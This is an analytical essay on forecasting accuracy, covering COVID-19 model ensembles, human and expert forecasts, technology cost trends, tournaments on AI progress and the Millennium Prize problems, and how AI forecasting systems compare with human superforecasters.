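Part of the problem in Europe was that about half of the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with only a few forecasts to combine. The American results for cases are therefore stronger evidence than the European ones that past accuracy didn't matter.

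Limiting the influence of any one model reduced the damage. When Ray and colleagues recalculated the US case forecasts with different caps on each model's weight, the ensemble did best with a cap of about 20 or 30 percent, and most of the improvement came near peaks. They ran this test after seeing the outcomes, so it probably overstates the benefit. In January 2022, two months after it started weighting models by past accuracy in its death forecasts, the Hub capped each model's weight in those forecasts at 30 percent.

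### Why the median was robust

The most consistent result was that the median of the forecasts was safer than the mean. The two ensembles usually had similar scores, but the mean occasionally failed badly. If five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,092, but the median is 120. Software errors, bad assumptions or unusual data did sometimes produce forecasts as extreme as the last one. After Ohio reported a large backlog of old deaths all at once in February 2021, forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

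A median can also miss a change that only one model predicts. At the start of the Delta wave, only Karlen-pypm predicted rapid growth, and its forecast could hardly shift an unweighted median of all the models. Overall, the median ensembles' case forecasts tended to be too low. Ray and colleagues considered screening out extreme forecasts, but noted that the only accurate forecast may look extreme when cases grow exponentially.

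### Human judgement against models

People can respond to news that nobody has built into a model. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked researchers and volunteers for weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. They averaged these forecasts and compared the average with an ensemble of other teams' models. They also ran two simple epidemiological models. One assumed that the reproduction number would stay at its latest value, and the other forecast deaths from earlier cases. The table gives scores relative to the ensemble for forecasts two weeks ahead, where figures below 1 are better.

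| Forecaster | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Constant reproduction number | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these forecasters predicted the turning point in Germany in November 2020, when cases stopped rising. The human forecasters adapted fastest afterwards and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the participants may have known about the partial lockdown announced on November 2 and the stricter testing rules that began on November 11. Models did better on deaths, where it helps to calculate the delay between infection and death exactly.

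The human forecasts had good central estimates but were badly overconfident. Their 90 percent intervals for cases contained the outcome 55 percent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 percent of the time four weeks ahead. The crowd was small, with a median of six people per forecast, and the only two who took part every week had helped write the study. In a follow-up from May to August 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people performed about as well as the European Hub's ensemble on both cases and deaths, although the results depended on details of the scoring.

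An earlier American comparison, which Bosse and colleagues describe, suggests that how well people forecast depends on their familiarity with the disease. People outperformed models on two ordinary influenza seasons but did slightly worse than models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then almost unknown in the Americas.

### Experts against the public

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts made in April 2020 by 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone answered four questions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of 2020, giving a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the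 answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

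The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, but their ranges contained the outcome much less often than the 75 percent expected of calibrated ranges. Anyone who planned hospital capacity from those ranges would probably have prepared for too few deaths. General skill with numbers doesn't explain most of the experts' advantage, because even the most numerate quarter of the public gave ranges that contained the number of deaths only 16 percent of the time.

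The public's errors partly cancelled out. Their median estimate of infections was too low by a factor of 25, but their estimate of the death rate was more than three times too high, so their estimate of deaths was too low by a factor of only about four. A score based on deaths alone would have made their understanding of the epidemic look better than it was.

The study is a limited test of track records because Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and defined them by occupation, not by past accuracy. The outcomes for infections and death rates are also estimates, since nobody counted every infection. Still, underestimation was common early in the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March 2020 whose median forecast of deaths for the whole year proved too low 16 days later.

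### Forecasting models written by AI

AI systems can now write epidemic models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes forecasting programs, the system scores them on past data, and a search algorithm chooses which ones the language model should develop further. For each period of the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a program using the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble.

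That comparison was unfair to the CDC's ensemble. Hospitals often report late, so a count of 100 admissions might later become 150. The teams behind the CDC's ensemble had to forecast from the first figure, but Google ran its test after the season, using the corrected one. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that using corrected figures explained virtually all of Google's 11 percent improvement. The two sets of forecasts were equally accurate where the latest figure had changed by no more than 1 percent, but Google's had 31 percent less error where it had changed by more than a quarter. Ray and colleagues had warned of this problem four years earlier.

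Google avoided this problem in its next test by submitting forecasts in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk add that the AI-written ensemble ranked first for all three diseases. This is an achievement because it competed against expert teams and nobody knew the outcomes in advance.

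Neither season tested the system on a break like Delta or Omicron. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak in hospital admissions was within 20 percent of the previous season's, as the agency had expected. The individual diseases, however, departed from experts' expectations. The RSV models also had little past data to work from, which is one of the difficulties forecasters face after a break.

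The original ERA method could have the same weakness as the weighted ensembles, because near the peak of a wave, the program with the best results over the past six weeks may be one that extends recent growth. For 2025–26, Google combined several programs instead of selecting one. This should reduce the risk, but we could measure by how much only in a season with a sudden change.

### A machine-learning model and five variants

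In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasting across structural breaks, using old data rather than forecasts from a system that health officials relied on at the time. They trained a language model on US data up to May 2021 and then left it unchanged. The model used case trends, vaccination figures, health policies and information about variants to predict whether each state's hospital admissions would rise or fall, choosing from five categories. The test covered 81 weeks and five periods, each dominated by a different variant or group of variants. In the last four periods, these were all forms of Omicron.

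Lu and colleagues compared the unchanged model with three alternatives. The first was a copy periodically retrained on new outcomes. The second was Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, with examples in its instructions. The third was their own system, EpiEvolve, which left the original model unchanged but added a memory of its past forecasts and errors. Each week, EpiEvolve gave the model similar past cases and rules drawn from repeated mistakes, with less weight on cases from before the latest shift. The table shows how often each chose the right category.

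| Method | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 59% | 71% | 64% | 43% | 46% |
| Periodically retrained | 59% | 70% | 63% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude with examples | 56% | 62% | 56% | 48% | 45% |
| EpiEvolve | 62% | 75% | 69% | 56% | 58% |

The unchanged model did better on BA.1, the first form of Omicron, than on Delta. Its accuracy then fell from 64 to 43 percent when BA.5 replaced BA.2 in mid-2022 and did not recover, so its good record through the first Omicron wave did not predict its later accuracy. BA.5 evaded antibodies better than earlier variants, which may have made the vaccination figures and past trends less informative.

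The ranking also changed, with the unchanged model beating Claude by 9 percentage points during BA.1 and losing to it by 5 during BA.5. Retraining slightly reduced accuracy in the two periods before BA.5 and improved it afterwards, much as the insurance against location shifts did for economic forecasts. EpiEvolve stayed ahead throughout, although its accuracy also fell by 12 points at BA.5. It took two weeks on average to recover from a change of variant, compared with five for the unchanged model.

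EpiEvolve's advantage over the unchanged model is more convincing than its advantage over the CDC's ensemble. Lu and colleagues report that the ensemble chose the right category only 14 percent of the time during BA.5. Random guessing among five categories would be right 20 percent of the time, so the low figure is probably due in part to how they converted the ensemble's numbers into categories. EpiEvolve's absolute accuracy may also be too high, because the system is built on Qwen3, a language model released in 2025 whose training text could have included accounts of the same waves it was forecasting.

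## Forecasting new technologies and the progress of AI

Many technologies have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, whereas an epidemic's growth rate can change within a week. Extending the recent trend is therefore one of the better ways to forecast what a technology will cost, even though it fails near the peak of an epidemic wave. It is less reliable for forecasting how the technology will affect society.

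### Cost trends

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) studied the historical costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift: every year it changes by the technology's usual percentage plus a random amount, and the random amounts accumulate. They then forecast later costs from earlier ones. The errors were a good match for those the model implied across technologies and horizons, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be.

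A simplified version of the model shows where the errors come from. Suppose the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus independent noise with standard deviation K, and a forecaster estimates the fixed amount from m years of data. Over the next t years, the noise adds a variance of tK². The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and looking t years ahead multiplies that mistake by t. Together,

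variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

If a cost falls by about 10 percent a year, K is 0.10 and the forecaster has 20 years of data, the central forecast for five years ahead is 61 percent of today's cost, with a 95 percent range from 37 to 99 percent. For 20 years ahead, the central forecast is 14 percent, with a range from 4 to 47 percent. At that horizon, half of the variance comes from not knowing the trend exactly.

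These ranges are right only if the underlying rate of decline stays the same. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with ranges that experts had given in earlier surveys and with forecasts from models that extended past data. The models did better than the experts, but almost every method underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policies and market forces had changed the structure of the whole energy sector.

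### Steady trends with sudden effects

A trend can continue while its effects on society change abruptly. Suppose a battery costs 100 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year, while the engine it could replace always costs 50. The battery becomes the cheaper option in the seventh year. A forecaster who extends the trend in the battery's cost will do well throughout, but one who predicts almost no sales will do equally well for six years and then fail badly, even though the cost has kept falling at the same rate.

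Reliability can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI system has to complete 100 steps without a mistake, and its chance of a mistake on each step starts at 4 percent and halves every year. Its chance of finishing the job rises from 2 percent to 13, 37, 61 and then 78 percent. The error rate follows a smooth trend, but within a few years an employer would see a useless system become a useful one.

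The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains two of his answers. Driverless cars provided 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland forecast that their share would reach 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030, almost exactly what a steady trend of doubling every year would produce.

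The median expert forecast that driverless cars would provide 7.3 percent of all trips in 2027, which would require their share to triple every year. The share can't keep tripling until 2030, because it would then reach 197 percent. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and physical barriers. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges slowly as people put them to use.

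### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether good forecasters can foresee AI progress is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the chance of human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had known outcomes.

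The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. Three of the measures are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
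| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we score these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82, which is worse than the experts' 0.58. Always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.25, better than either group.

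Four results are too few to show how large the experts' advantage is. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI, favouring it by a factor of about 65. But the results aren't independent, because better language models raise scores on every test at once. In the extreme case, where one underlying advance decides all four, the joint probability can be as high as the lowest of the four individual probabilities, which is 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the superforecasters. The evidence then favours the experts by a factor of about four.

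Both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected more change in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to expect change rather than from better knowledge of AI.

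Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

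Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the extended trend.

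The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk to believe. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were no more or less worried than the rest. A limited test could produce that result even if more accurate forecasters did tend to give higher or lower risk estimates. If the resolved questions measured skill with a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.11 (0.2 × √0.3), which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. For now, the participants' records don't help in choosing between one who fears extinction from AI and one who doesn't.

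### Benchmarks, revenue and public attention

Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. He found no bias overall, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

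The combined forecasts beat a uniform forecast, which treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely, on only about 70 percent of questions. They were less accurate than Metaculus forecasts of quantities usually are, even though the tournament offered prize money. Prieto warns against reading much into some of the other measures. For example, one set of questions is based on a list of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations rather than AI.

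People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents expected fast progress. According to Epoch AI's analysis, half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
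|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
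| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast would have been, although only narrowly on SWE-Bench Verified. This shows that informed people can forecast benchmark scores well while the scores are changing fast. It is consistent with the earlier tournament, because a median of 421 people is more accurate than most individuals and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three.

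Their forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate. AI revenue was nearly double what they expected, and public concern about AI was less than a third of what they expected. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave only a 30 percent chance that it would raise this rating to "high", but it did. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of weapon, but had underestimated how much models could help people with little training.

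Respondents made two different mistakes in their Cybench forecasts, judging by the reasons they gave. Some said the test was hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Their forecasts were therefore about what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

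Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did little to settle a disagreement about the long run. One possible reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean for the economy.

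### The Millennium Prize question

Forecasts about mathematics show how far a question's official answer can differ from the event people care about. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture by August 2025, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters over the next four weeks. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters. For 2040, the experts' median was 60 percent, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

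Mayland gave a probability of 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He had read the prize rules, because he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution be published in an approved outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. An official solution by the end of 2027 would therefore have needed publication by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. For the Poincaré conjecture, the institute's decision came seven years after publication.

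Mayland's higher figure for 2030 came mainly from a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or publicity. He thought other forecasters might have missed the statement or given more weight to the prize rules than he did.

The problems were solved much sooner than most of the panel seem to have expected. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also describes rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes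 Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. His release, the primary source, consists of a written announcement and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

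Other people confirmed the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorem in the code was actually the Riemann hypothesis and that several independently written programs accepted the proof.

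There was little warning. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Claude, in August, that failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a result about a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That may have been a fair description of the August result, but a forecast for the rest of the year based on it would have been badly wrong.

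The official answer will take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) called the Riemann proof historic but said that reaching a rigorous human understanding of it would be arduous. It also defended the "unhurried" pace of the institute's evaluation. The required two-year wait begins only when an approved outlet publishes a proof, so one published in mid-2027 could qualify in mid-2029 at the earliest. For solutions in which AI only assisted, LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

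Mayland's forecast of 2 percent for 2027 will therefore almost certainly earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems before 2027 began. The same forecast would have scored 0.96 if the question had been only whether a proof would exist, though he would presumably have answered that question differently. His score will reflect his skill in reading the rules and will not be evidence of whether he can foresee what AI will do.

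The forecasts for 2030 are even harder to interpret, because they combine two probabilities. One forecaster might have reached 20.5 percent by estimating a 41 percent chance of a proof in time and a 50 percent chance that the institute would then accept it by the deadline. Another might have reached the same figure from estimates of 22 and 93 percent. The second forecaster was much more surprised by the events of 2026, but both will get the same score.

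If the institute accepts an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40 percent forecast will score 0.36 and the median forecasts about 0.63. If the institute takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, he will score 0.16 and the medians 0.04. The forecasters' ranking now depends on how quickly journal editors and a prize committee act, so it will be weak evidence of who understood AI better.

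Other questions on the subject used different definitions. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which the Metaculus user isinlor opened in 2020, stood at 38 percent in a forecast from 230 people. Seventeen Metaculus users forecast when an AI system working independently would settle one of the problems in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2035, with a 26.5 percent chance before 2030. Requiring independence and peer review should push the date back, so part of the gap between that median and the events of 2026 is due to the question rather than the forecasters.

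### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, summarises their abilities as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50 percent horizon of ten hours means the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The system's 80 percent horizon is much shorter, because it succeeds four times out of five only on easier tasks.

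Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked how long the best 80 percent horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the other two.

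The expert and superforecaster medians would be right only if the record grew by just 10 to 13 percent in the nearly eight months that remained. METR's more recent figures make that very unlikely. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that 50 percent horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

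Those 27 hours aren't directly comparable with the forecast of 3.5, because the two figures use different reliabilities and different tasks. A rough conversion assumes that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50 percent horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80 percent horizon, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long, or about 7 hours. It would be shorter if the odds fall more slowly with length. Alternatively, if the 80 percent horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December. The two estimates differ widely, but both are at least twice the forecasts.

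The medians rose from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 in December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, matching METR's original 2025 estimate from several years of models. The panel's longer forecasts implied much slower growth. The median forecast had the 80 percent horizon reaching eight hours only in 2030, which after 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would mean a doubling time of more than two years. The medians on different questions can come from different experts, so no single expert need have held both views, but the panel as a whole seems to have expected growth to slow sharply.

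### Why forecasters expected too little

Outdated starting points explain some of these errors. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualized revenue, but the OpenAI portion was four months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. On that calculation, the old figure accounts for about two fifths of the error. The time-horizon forecasts had a similar problem, because the record LEAP gave its panel was out of date before the survey closed.

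Forecasters also sometimes ignored trends they could have extended, as did the respondents who simply called Cybench hard. Simple trend extension did well in the 2022 tournament, which loosely fits this explanation. But that result covers all 38 questions, including the slow-moving ones, so it doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

On revenue and time horizons, however, many forecasters did use the trend, but it became steeper. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even with the right starting figure, threefold growth would have given $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. In the model of technology costs, this is a change in the average yearly rate, which the forecaster's range of uncertainty does not include. If a forecaster assumes that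 a horizon doubles every seven months but it doubles every 3.6, the forecast is too low by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

The misses could also come from a few tests that happened to go unusually well. This is a reasonable objection to the 2022 tournament taken alone, because it had only four AI results and they were closely related. It is less convincing once we add the Metaculus questions from 2019, the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts for 2025, and LEAP's forecasts from 2026, because these involve different people, tests and years, and the errors mostly run in the same direction.

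The pattern has exceptions. SWE-Bench Verified scores and public concern about technology both rose less than forecasters expected. A forecaster who raised every forecast in response to the early misses would have done worse on both, and much worse on hydrogen. The evidence supports the narrower correction of expecting faster progress on well-defined tests of AI and checking whether growth has recently sped up before extending a long-run average.

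Superforecasters may already have made such a correction. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of historical importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap. The superforecasters had also come to expect faster progress than the experts on time horizons. Their median date for the eight-hour mark was 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

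Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but not on this question four years later. METR's recent figures suggest that 2028 is also too late. At the seven-month doubling time, the 80 percent horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours by about February 2027, or by October 2026 at the faster rate.

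## What the records of AI forecasters show

The language models whose progress people underestimated can also make forecasts. In 2024 and early 2025 they were less accurate than the best human forecasters, but by the summer of 2026 the leading systems were about as accurate on the questions in the main tests. AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions a year, far more than any person could, but their live records go back only to 2024, so they provide little evidence about structural breaks.

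### How an AI forecaster works

A language model's training data end on a date called its knowledge cutoff, so it needs later news to forecast current events. Developers build a program around the model, called a scaffold, that searches for that news and combines several forecasts.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two such systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One, from the company Cassi, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent articles and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction market and this probability is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. The other system, from the AI company xAI, was much simpler. It gave an early version of the Grok 4.20 model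 the question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. In January 2026 the two systems were tied on ForecastBench.

Combining forecasts helps because a model can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents research each question independently. When the researchers asked another model to merge the agents' forecasts, it gave too much weight to extreme ones and did worse than a simple average. The model was more useful when given the narrower task of finding points on which the agents disagreed and searching for evidence to settle them.

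Language models also tend to give forecasts too close to 50 percent. According to Alur and colleagues, a model may forecast 60 percent when the true probability is 85. A common correction is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2, a forecast of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94 percent (16 to 1). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a similar correction improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

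If developers choose the correction using past questions, it can make forecasts worse after a break. Suppose events that a model rates at 80 percent have been happening 94 percent of the time, and the correction raises those forecasts to 94 percent. If the world then becomes less predictable and such events happen only 80 percent of the time, the corrected forecasts will have an expected Brier score of 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 expected without the correction.

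Some AI forecasters also rely openly on continuity. Metaculus reminds its own bots in a standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Among the prize-winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament, 40 percent of the top 15 calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7 percent of the bottom half. These habits help in most years and contributed to the bots' records, but they would lead to systematic errors if the status quo began to change more often.

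### Where accuracy stands

In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues estimated that AI would take about a year to make that much progress and would catch up in November. AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

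The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Gaps as large as those observed would be unsurprising between equally good forecasters. The results don't prove that the systems are as good as the superforecasters, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

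Metaculus compares AI with people who answer the same questions at the same time. In each of the seasons below, a group of its professional forecasters answered some of the questions in its bot tournament, without the bots being able to see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

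If the bots give an event an 80 percent chance, the professionals give it 90 percent, and it happens, the bots score −11.8. The table gives the average score per question. The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
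| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, the gap in the second quarter of 2025 would mean that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 22 percent more probability than the bots did. By the summer of 2026 the difference was 0.3 percent. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for that season, which implies the rough interval in the table, so either side could be several points better. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring, a true gap of 1.25 points would equal two standard errors with about 850 questions, but the professionals answered 99.

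Individual results have moved in the same direction. The best bot outscored only one of the ten professionals in the spring, but six of ten in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. De Neufville, a superforecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, although he now works with an AI forecasting company. He compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a direct comparison.

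A chart on Metaculus's website shows a larger gap between AI and professionals, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the chart covers only general-purpose models without specialised scaffolds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that these models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

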